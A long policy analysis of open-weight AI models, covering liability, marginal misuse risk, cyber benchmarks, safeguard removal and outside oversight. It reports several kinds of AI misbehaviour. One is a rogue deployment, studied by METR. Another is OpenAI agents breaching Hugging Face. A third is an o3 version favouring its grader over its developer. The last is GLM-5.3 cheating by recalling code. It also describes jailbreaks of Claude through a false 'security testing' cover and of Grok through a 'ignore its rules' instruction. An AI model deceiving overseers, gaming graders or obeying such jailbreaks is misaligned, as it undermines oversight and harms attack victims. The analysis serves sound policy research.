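**Commercial release.** Suppose a company published the weights to attract customers to its paid services. In Europe, the claimant can sue it as the manufacturer of a defective component if the court considers the release commercial. She would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. The company will blame the fine-tuning, but her expert can compare the original and fine-tuned models, as in the pharmacy case.

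In 1,000 trials of each model, the original might miss the emergency 20 times and the fine-tuned model 300 times. If fine-tuning corrected none of the original's mistakes, it accounts for 280 of the 300 misses, or 93%, and the developer of the original has a strong defence. If the original instead misses the emergency 200 times, then on the same assumption fine-tuning accounts for only 100 of the 300 misses, or 33%, and the mistake more likely came from the original model. The firm has a weak legal position in both cases, because it sold an assistant that missed the emergency 30% of the time.

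An American court would consider the same experiment and would also ask whether the developer had been careless, since a model can perform badly at triage without being defective as a general chatbot. A developer that had promoted its model for medical use would be in a much weaker position than one that had warned against that use.

**Closed API.** In the last version, the firm customises a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service. The developer sells access, so it clearly supplied the model commercially. In Europe, the developer would also find it hard to argue that the modification was outside its control, because it authorised the modification and ran it on its own computers. It could still try to show that the defect came from the firm's design or instructions, including the examples the firm supplied.

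The developer now has most of the evidence about the model, including both sets of weights, and may have retired the version that the clinic used. The patient has to ask a court for access. In Europe, if the developer refused to comply with a disclosure order, the court would presume that the product was defective, which may help her more than an expert's report would. An American court can order disclosure and penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. A developer may still contest every request if it has something to hide, and the patient may settle before she sees the records because she has medical bills to pay.

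### Whether openness made the answer clearer

Openness made it easier to find out what went wrong in the clinic, because the patient's expert could compare the two models without the developer's help. But it also made the developer's liability less certain. The developer of the closed model plainly sold something and kept control of it, while the developer of the open model can dispute both points. The patient's claim against the firm hardly changed. Openness therefore helps her if she needs to prove where the mistake arose and the firm can pay, but hurts her if the firm is bankrupt and only the developer has money.

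Few courts have had reason to consider who is liable when an open model causes harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that the harm resulted from the modification.

In Europe, the most useful ruling would come from the Court of Justice, which interprets European law for all 27 member states. The court would decide whether a company that gives away a model's weights while selling related services is supplying the weights in the course of a commercial activity. If the court decides that it is, the developers of most leading open models will be liable for defects in them without proof of carelessness. In the United States, a state supreme court would have to decide whether the same company has commercially distributed a product. That ruling would bind only that state's courts,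 though others might follow it, and people could still sue for negligence either way.

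## How much open release adds to misuse

A court deciding whether a developer was careless to publish a model has to consider what the release changed. Criminals had search engines, hacking tools and chatbots before any given model came out, and many would have carried on without it. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without the model.

### Working out a marginal risk

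Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Applied to criminals who break into hospital networks and demand a ransom, it goes roughly like this:

1. Name the threat: who attacks whom, and how a model would help.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how often the criminals succeed with the tools they already have.
3. List the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and police work.
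4. Estimate how much harm the release adds, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily the hospitals could defend themselves against the addition.

The method also requires analysts to state their assumptions, because most of these numbers are guesses.

Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten hospitals a year and succeed 5% of the time, which makes 50 successful attacks. A new open model lets each gang attack 20 hospitals and raises its success rate to 6%, so the total rises by 70 to 120. If the hospitals then use the same model to find and fix their weak spots, and the success rate drops to 4%, the total is 80 and the release has added 30 successful attacks. At a success rate of 2.5%, it would have added none. A laboratory test of the model can help with the fourth step, but it provides little evidence of how many gangs there are or how quickly hospitals install updates.

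Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had not established the marginal risk. A typical study showed that a chatbot could supply dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine supplied it too.

The US government adopted the same approach in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, compares the risk of open models with that of other existing technologies, including closed models. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor open models, especially how long they take to catch up with closed ones. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions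 might emerge only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

Two years later, the first part of that conclusion needs updating for cyberattacks. Government testers now measure the delay that the NTIA wanted measured, and open models can carry out attacks that would have been far beyond any open model of 2024. There is still little evidence that people have used this ability to do much more damage.

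### How far open models trail closed ones

The best public estimate of the delay comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute tested models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and 8 usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated company networks that a model had to attack on its own from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines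 and 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The institute then matched each open model with an earlier closed model that had performed about as well. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on the short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also did not try hard to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared.

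American figures are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the same model with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since estimated how far the newer GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Tester | What it measured | Open model | Closed models it matched | Delay |
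|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading models of the time | About 8 months |
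| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Leading models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

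GLM-5.3 crossed that line a few weeks later. Z.AI unveiled it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks after that. In September, CAISI assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

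Fifty successes in 410 attempts is 12.2%, and 56 is 13.7%. Even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three percentage points between equally good models, so the test cannot show that Mythos Preview is better at this. But by August, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model. According to Z.AI's own figures, reported for Reuters by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which awards points for partial progress, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

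The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen invented attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests, the model had to find flaws planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, it drew on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw without much skill. Pogorelec reports that closed models do this too. It may therefore not affect the comparison between open and closed models much, but it makes all of them look better at finding new flaws than they are.

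Epoch AI ran an experiment with security flaws that no model could have memorised. Software makers often publish a security fix in their public code days or weeks before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser with little help. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and would have let a malicious website read files on a visitor's machine. Each took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian technology news item. Each also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model found itself and Mozilla has since fixed. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent roughly $100,000.

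These results show how long it takes for an ability to become freely available. Marginal risk also depends on what criminals could use in the meantime. Mythos Preview was available only to vetted organisations, so GLM-5.3 gave the public an ability that nobody had been selling openly at full strength. But by July, four publicly released closed models had also completed "The Last Ones" in tests with their safeguards switched off. A criminal who could reliably get past the safeguards on one of those models would have gained less from GLM-5.3.

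### How long safeguards last

Removing a published model's safeguards costs far less than training the model. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That might deter casual misuse, but not a gang that demands six-figure ransoms.

Some open models have safeguards so weak that users hardly need to remove them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and AISI's testers were "largely unimpeded" by those of the open models they examined. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than other Chinese open models, but it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI (2026) adds that this resistance makes little difference once people run the model themselves, because they can then get round the safeguards.

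A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data that software had filtered to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated tests but learned far less about the dangerous subjects.

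The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the equivalent of more than 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which train a finished model to forget, failed after less than a tenth as much training. An attacker who can collect that much good material on biological weapons, and has the expertise to choose it, probably needs the model less.

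Filtering has two important limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web or read a stolen manual regains some of the ability. Filtering would probably also be hard to apply to cyberattacks. Instructions for growing a virus come in recognisable documents, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program well. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would make the model bad at coding, the task most of its customers want it for.

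OpenAI combined filtering with a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Acting as a well-funded attacker would, they trained one version of the model, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The biology version did slightly better than other open models on some tests, but not by enough to change what open models made possible.

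The result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but OpenAI's team had limited time, while people who download a model can keep improving their methods for years.

Few developers have followed the example. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open models, because they lack the built-in filters and restricted access that reduce some of the danger of closed ones. Z.AI, which helped write that advice, said it would strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights and limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. The stronger safeguards seem to have achieved little, given what Anthropic's testers could do with the model a month later.

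### Abusive and non-consensual imagery

The link between open models and actual harm is clearest for sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts look at each video, so the count is a reliable minimum. They learn about the tools mostly from hidden forums, where offenders describe adapting freely available models and running them offline. These posts are good evidence that offenders use open models, but they do not show what share of the videos was made with them.

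For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell searched public repositories for image generators modified to depict a particular real person. They found nearly 35,000, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the people depicted were women, many of them not especially famous, and the models' descriptions often made a sexual purpose clear. All the generators were adapted from open models, because nobody can publish a modified copy of a model whose weights are secret. The study could not count the images people then made on their own computers.

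Most of the models were on a site called Civitai, which banned depictions of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Closed models can also produce such images in enormous quantities. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had recently posted there. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualised" was broad and included people in swimwear. Even so, this may be the largest episode of its kind measured so far, and it came from a closed service whose owner had set weak limits.

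X then restricted the feature under pressure from several governments. Nobody could have restricted the 35,000 models in the repositories in the same way. People could fake nude photographs before AI, but each picture took skill and time, and the existing defences (moderation by websites and image editors' reluctance to do the work) do not stop someone with a private generator. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues already considered the marginal risk of open models real for this kind of harm, and later evidence has strengthened that conclusion.

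### Fraud

Data on AI fraud include large totals but almost no information about the models used. In 2025, the FBI received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to it. These figures depend on victims recognising AI, which a good fake is designed to prevent, and even those who do can hardly tell whether a voice on the phone came from an open or a closed model.

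Even a famous case may not show whether open release contributed to the misuse. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. The police described how the fraud worked, but the public still does not know which software made the faces.

Sellers of criminal chatbots use both open and closed models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under the name WormGPT, whose sellers promise that they will write scam emails without refusing. It got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, through its paid API. The person running the second product had simply told Grok to ignore its rules. In August 2025 Anthropic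 reported finding a romance scam chatbot that relied partly on its model Claude and had more than 10,000 monthly users.

One experiment suggests that open models might add to misuse by making personalized phishing cheaper. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Ordinary spam persuaded 12% of the recipients to click a link. Emails that an AI system had researched and written for each person persuaded 54%, the same share as emails by human experts, but the AI's emails cost a small fraction as much.

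The models in that experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were closed. A fraudster therefore doesn't need an open model to write a convincing email, and a better open model will probably not make the email much more convincing. An open model may let the fraudster write more emails, because there is no provider to notice 100,000 similar requests and close the account. The size of this advantage depends on how often providers close such accounts and how hard it is to open another. Nobody has published good figures on either, so the marginal risk for fraud could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

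### Cyberattacks

The best-documented AI-assisted attack used a closed model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, disclosed that a group Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers had told Claude that they were testing the targets' defences for a legitimate security firm. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes hindered the hackers by reporting that it had stolen passwords that did not work.

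Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, investigated it for about ten days, and banned the accounts as it found them. The case is evidence for both sides, since it shows that a capable state will use a closed model despite its safeguards, but also that the developer could detect the attack, stop it and warn the victims.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had found a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand.

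There are fewer confirmed cases with open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that malicious software sent to government officials got its instructions from Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The team could identify the model because the software contained its name. The software sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have seen them. If the hackers had used their own server, the investigators would have had less evidence.

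A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to run on an AI model. The ransomware used OpenAI's gpt-oss on a local machine and turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

No public count gives the share of attacks that used open models. The release of GLM-5.3 offers rougher evidence, because several people had predicted what would happen when an open model reached the level of Mythos Preview. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed.

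A rush of critical flaws in widely used software and several large break-ins followed, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert says he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He points out that a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker who wanted to use the Firefox flaw, for example, would still have to build a website and get people to visit it. A rush of discovered flaws may also mean that defenders are looking harder.

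Two months is also too soon to judge. IBM puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. At that pace, the victim of a break-in at the end of August 2026 would contain it in late April 2027. So the absence of a visible disaster is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, which were about sudden and obvious damage, but it is very weak evidence against a steady increase in theft and spying.

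### Why the record understates misuse of open models

Almost everything known about the misuse of closed models comes from the companies that run them. They keep logs, employ people to look for abuse, and publish some of what they find. No company does this for a model that someone runs on a private machine.

Suppose criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times and private copies of open models 1,000 times. Providers discover and publish 10% of the first group. Investigators learn which model was used in 1% of the second group, because somebody left the model's name in a program or the police seized a computer. The public record will contain 100 cases with closed models and 10 with open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models account for 91% of the misuse, when the true figure is 50%.

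Nobody knows both the rate at which investigators discover private misuse of open models and the rate for closed services, so the counts of known cases can't be corrected. If the rate for open models were one hundredth of the rate for closed services, ten known cases involving open models and 100 involving closed services would mean that open models accounted for ten times as much misuse. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence for supporters of open release. But opponents can't assume that the missing cases exist, because there would also be a shortage if criminals found open models inconvenient and seldom used them.

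Serious attackers may prefer open models. Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that they are unlikely to rely heavily on services where a dedicated team watches and blocks them when they can take an open model that is only months behind and train it for their purposes. This is plausible, though the Chinese group that used Claude evidently thought the better model was worth the risk.

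The bias can run in either direction. Researchers can count deepfake models on Civitai because the site is public, but nobody outside a closed company can count the requests it receives for deepfakes. Reporting habits can also distort the totals. The American clearing house for reports of child abuse images received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025. Bloomberg found that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had been checking material collected to train its models, so the total was a poor measure of what offenders were doing with AI.

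### What defenders gain

The fifth step of the method is to ask what defenders can do in response, and open models are one of the tools they can use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 analysed the attack after closed models had refused to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI has offered to scan public software projects for flaws with one of its models. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for weaknesses in code.

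Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. The lower prices are available to attackers as well as defenders. A small hospital, for example, could afford to check much more of its software, without sending details of its network to another company.

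Whether defenders gain more than attackers is disputed. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because they far outnumber attackers, have more computers, and can examine their own software before releasing it. He adds that a skilled team could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so attackers have less to gain from it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

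The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on speed. Mozilla had already published fixes for some of the flaws in each attack, but users had not yet received them. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw only after learning of the attacks. Installing the fix is often the slow part of defence, and a better model doesn't help much with a hospital scanner that nobody is allowed to update. The experiment also supports Saxe to some extent, since Mozilla could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users, and Chrome withstood the same approach.

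Defenders can also get help without an open release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is a larger benefit than has been documented for any open model so far. But Anthropic chose who took part, whereas an open model also reaches organisations that nobody would have thought to select and those that a provider's filters would block, as they did Hugging Face. The marginal benefit of open release for defence is therefore what it gives to people whom such programmes leave out, and nobody has measured that either.

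### What to measure for each kind of harm

The most direct way to measure how much an open model helps cyberattackers would be a randomised trial. Teams with similar skills would attack simulated networks defended by real people. All the teams would have ordinary tools and publicly available closed models with their safeguards on, and half would also have the new open model with its safeguards removed. The difference in success between the two groups would be the model's uplift, the extra ability it gives an attacker. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

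Such trials have to be fairly large. If 30% of teams succeeded without the open model and 50% with it, the organisers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the trial as closed models and defences improved. To estimate harm from the result, they would need to know how many real attackers use open models. Companies that investigate break-ins could help by recording in every case whether they found signs of an AI model and which kind it was, or that they could not tell.

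The best evidence on abusive images is probably on the computers that police seize. Police forces could examine a random sample and record which software made the images, and whether it ran on the computer itself or on a company's service. A sample of 400 would give the share made each way to within about five percentage points. The sample would include only offenders who had been caught, so researchers should compare those whom the police found through their AI use with those found in other ways.

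For fraud, investigators could do the same with servers from scam operations, and closed providers could publish how many accounts they ban for fraud, how long each had been active and how many came back. A private copy of an open model helps fraudsters very little if they can return within an hour of being banned, but it helps them a good deal if a ban keeps them out for weeks.

For biological weapons, nobody can wait to count incidents, so the evidence will have to come from trials in which people with some training attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, with and without the open model. The group without it should still be able to search the internet and use closed models. Before the developer publishes the weights, testers would have to run the trial and fine-tune the model as hard as a well-funded attacker would.

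## Oversight without published weights, and duties for those who publish them

Testers who want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon need to examine it before its developer publishes the weights. Until then they can use it only on the developer's terms, like anyone testing a closed model. If closed developers offered good enough terms, outsiders could check their claims without published weights, and supporters of open models would lose one of their main arguments. If developers and repositories took on duties that made open release safer, that would also remove one of the main arguments against it.

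### Ways into a closed model

| Kind of oversight | Who chooses the tester | What the public learns | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests through the ordinary service | Testers choose themselves | Whatever they publish | They can lose their accounts |
| Vetted access to the model's internals | The developer | What the contract allows | Usually nothing happens |
| Government testing before release | The government | What the government decides to publish | Nothing, where testing is voluntary |
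| California and New York disclosure laws | Nobody, as neither requires an audit | The developer's own plan and reports | The state can seek a fine |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | A summary | The state can seek a fine |

Anyone with an account can send requests to a closed model and study the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It costs an independent researcher little, but the developer's filters can hide what the model can do. The developer can also close the account of a researcher whose requests look like an attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, favours safe harbours to protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

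With white-box access, a tester can also examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, as anyone can with downloaded weights. Developers of closed models decide who gets this access. Charnock and colleagues think it would reveal dangers that testers miss when they can only question the model. They also understand why developers hesitate. An evaluator might leak what it learned about the safeguards or carry one company's methods to another, and the developer's staff would have to supervise the work. They expect contracts, temporary accounts and controlled computers to solve most of these problems, as they do in other industries.

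Evaluators who test a model before release often run short of time, a limit that researchers studying a published model don't face. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for, but it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, according to a passage the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shortage is mainly of people's time, since they need weeks to design new tests and read the results. Running the tests is faster, and five days at 20 requests a minute is enough for 144,000 conversations. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

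A government institute can choose its own tests, and it may know things about weapons that private evaluators do not. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing these institutes with security agencies, so that classified knowledge can shape the tests without becoming public. Everyone else would have to trust the institute's summary. AISI has mostly tested closed models by agreement with their developers, so a developer that refuses loses little except goodwill. Amodei's proposal would make tests compulsory.

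### What outside evaluators have been able to see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much deeper access can add. METR asked whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's raw reasoning and see private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. Published weights could not have answered this question, because the answer depends partly on each company's security. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

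The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could remove private information from it, and any company could quietly withdraw before approving the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen only the other four and would not have known that any had withdrawn. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

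The inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had a narrower scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* records that the investigators planned two days on OpenAI's premises and that OpenAI invited them back twice. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI published its own account of how it arose on the same day, which the investigators had no mandate to check. OpenAI said that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it.

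Apollo Research proposes letting outsiders examine training by testing intermediate versions of a model, inspecting the training data and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. In one scenario, after extra training on invented documents, a late version followed the preferences of the system grading it over the developer's in 87% of trials, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A vetted auditor with access to the earlier versions could therefore learn more about this behavior than the public could from the final weights alone.

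A different problem arises when the evaluator has secrets too, such as questions that a developer could train its next model to answer. In the summer of 2026 Google and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, tried to protect both the questions and the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), by a team led by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined, describes the method:

1. Google and AVERI approve the software that will run the test.
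2. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI's encrypted questions enter a protected area of a Google computer.
3. The model answers the questions there, where Google cannot read them and AVERI cannot see the weights.
4. AVERI alone decrypts and grades the answers.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. A 2024 trial had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports.

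AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect, and Google's own services verified that the protected area was genuine. According to the report, the method added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the effort went into contracts and code review. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public never saw a score and could verify nothing about Gemini's safety. The method makes it harder for a developer to train for a test, but the evaluator still has only black-box access.

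AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts credits for using their models. Its director Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has suggested that the industry could pool money for audits, or that companies could pay for auditors they don't choose. Either would help with the problem METR describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, sorts audits into four levels, from a brief check of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compared the outside testing being done in January 2026 to the lowest level.

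### Laws that require disclosure

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, the California law on safety plans and incident reports. Neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The public therefore gets the developer's own account, which may leave out trade secrets.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires audits. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary of the findings. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the larger penalty is about 0.6%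 of annual revenue, so a developer with a serious problem might choose to pay it rather than disclose the problem.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether the company complies with its own published standards. A developer that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may reveal more than the audit because an employee may know about an abandoned test that no outsider would think to ask about. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates.

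These laws mostly help with verification. Incident reports could also help with tracing, because investigators could learn from them that a company's model had misbehaved at about the time of an attack. The laws affect liability mainly because a jury could hold a developer to the plan it published. The revenue threshold spares universities and small companies the cost of an audit, but it would also spare a foreign developer with low revenue and a very capable open model.

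### Stricter thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues designed their framework for developers that intend to publish weights. It judges a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, and what controls surround it.
- Threat source: who might misuse it, and what might go wrong by accident.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that would make a serious harm possible.
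- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Publishing its weights removes the provider's controls and gives the model to everyone at once, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups that can fine-tune it as skilfully as its developer could. The first three dimensions all become worse, even though the weights have not changed. The fourth may improve, because hospitals can use the model to find flaws in their own software.

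That is why Tse and colleagues want the danger threshold for open models set at a lower level of capability. Suppose a closed provider's controls stop three-quarters of the harm its model would otherwise cause. An open model only a quarter as dangerous would then do as much harm.

The framework contains no such numbers. It relies on each developer's overall judgement of its own product, and two careful developers could disagree about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to judge. Tse and colleagues tie the threshold to the society that receives the model, but published weights reach every country at the same time, including those whose hospitals seldom update their software. If a developer used the least prepared country as its standard, it could publish hardly any model with strong hacking skills.

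The framework tries to limit the burden on small developers. A model that surpasses the best closed ones should have the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only a simple evaluation. This testing helps with verification if the developer publishes the results. Tse and colleagues leave open who is liable when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

### Staged release and restricted downloads

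For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend limiting access or widening it in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Z.AI's security partners had about two weeks, half the time the European code considers appropriate, unless they began before Z.AI announced the model. There must also be a real possibility of stopping a staged release. If the developer has already promised a publication date, early testers can report a danger but probably can't prevent the release, although software makers might use the time to fix flaws.

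For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues would let only verified researchers download the weights. They compare this with dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to genetic and health data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can experiment with a model without downloading it.

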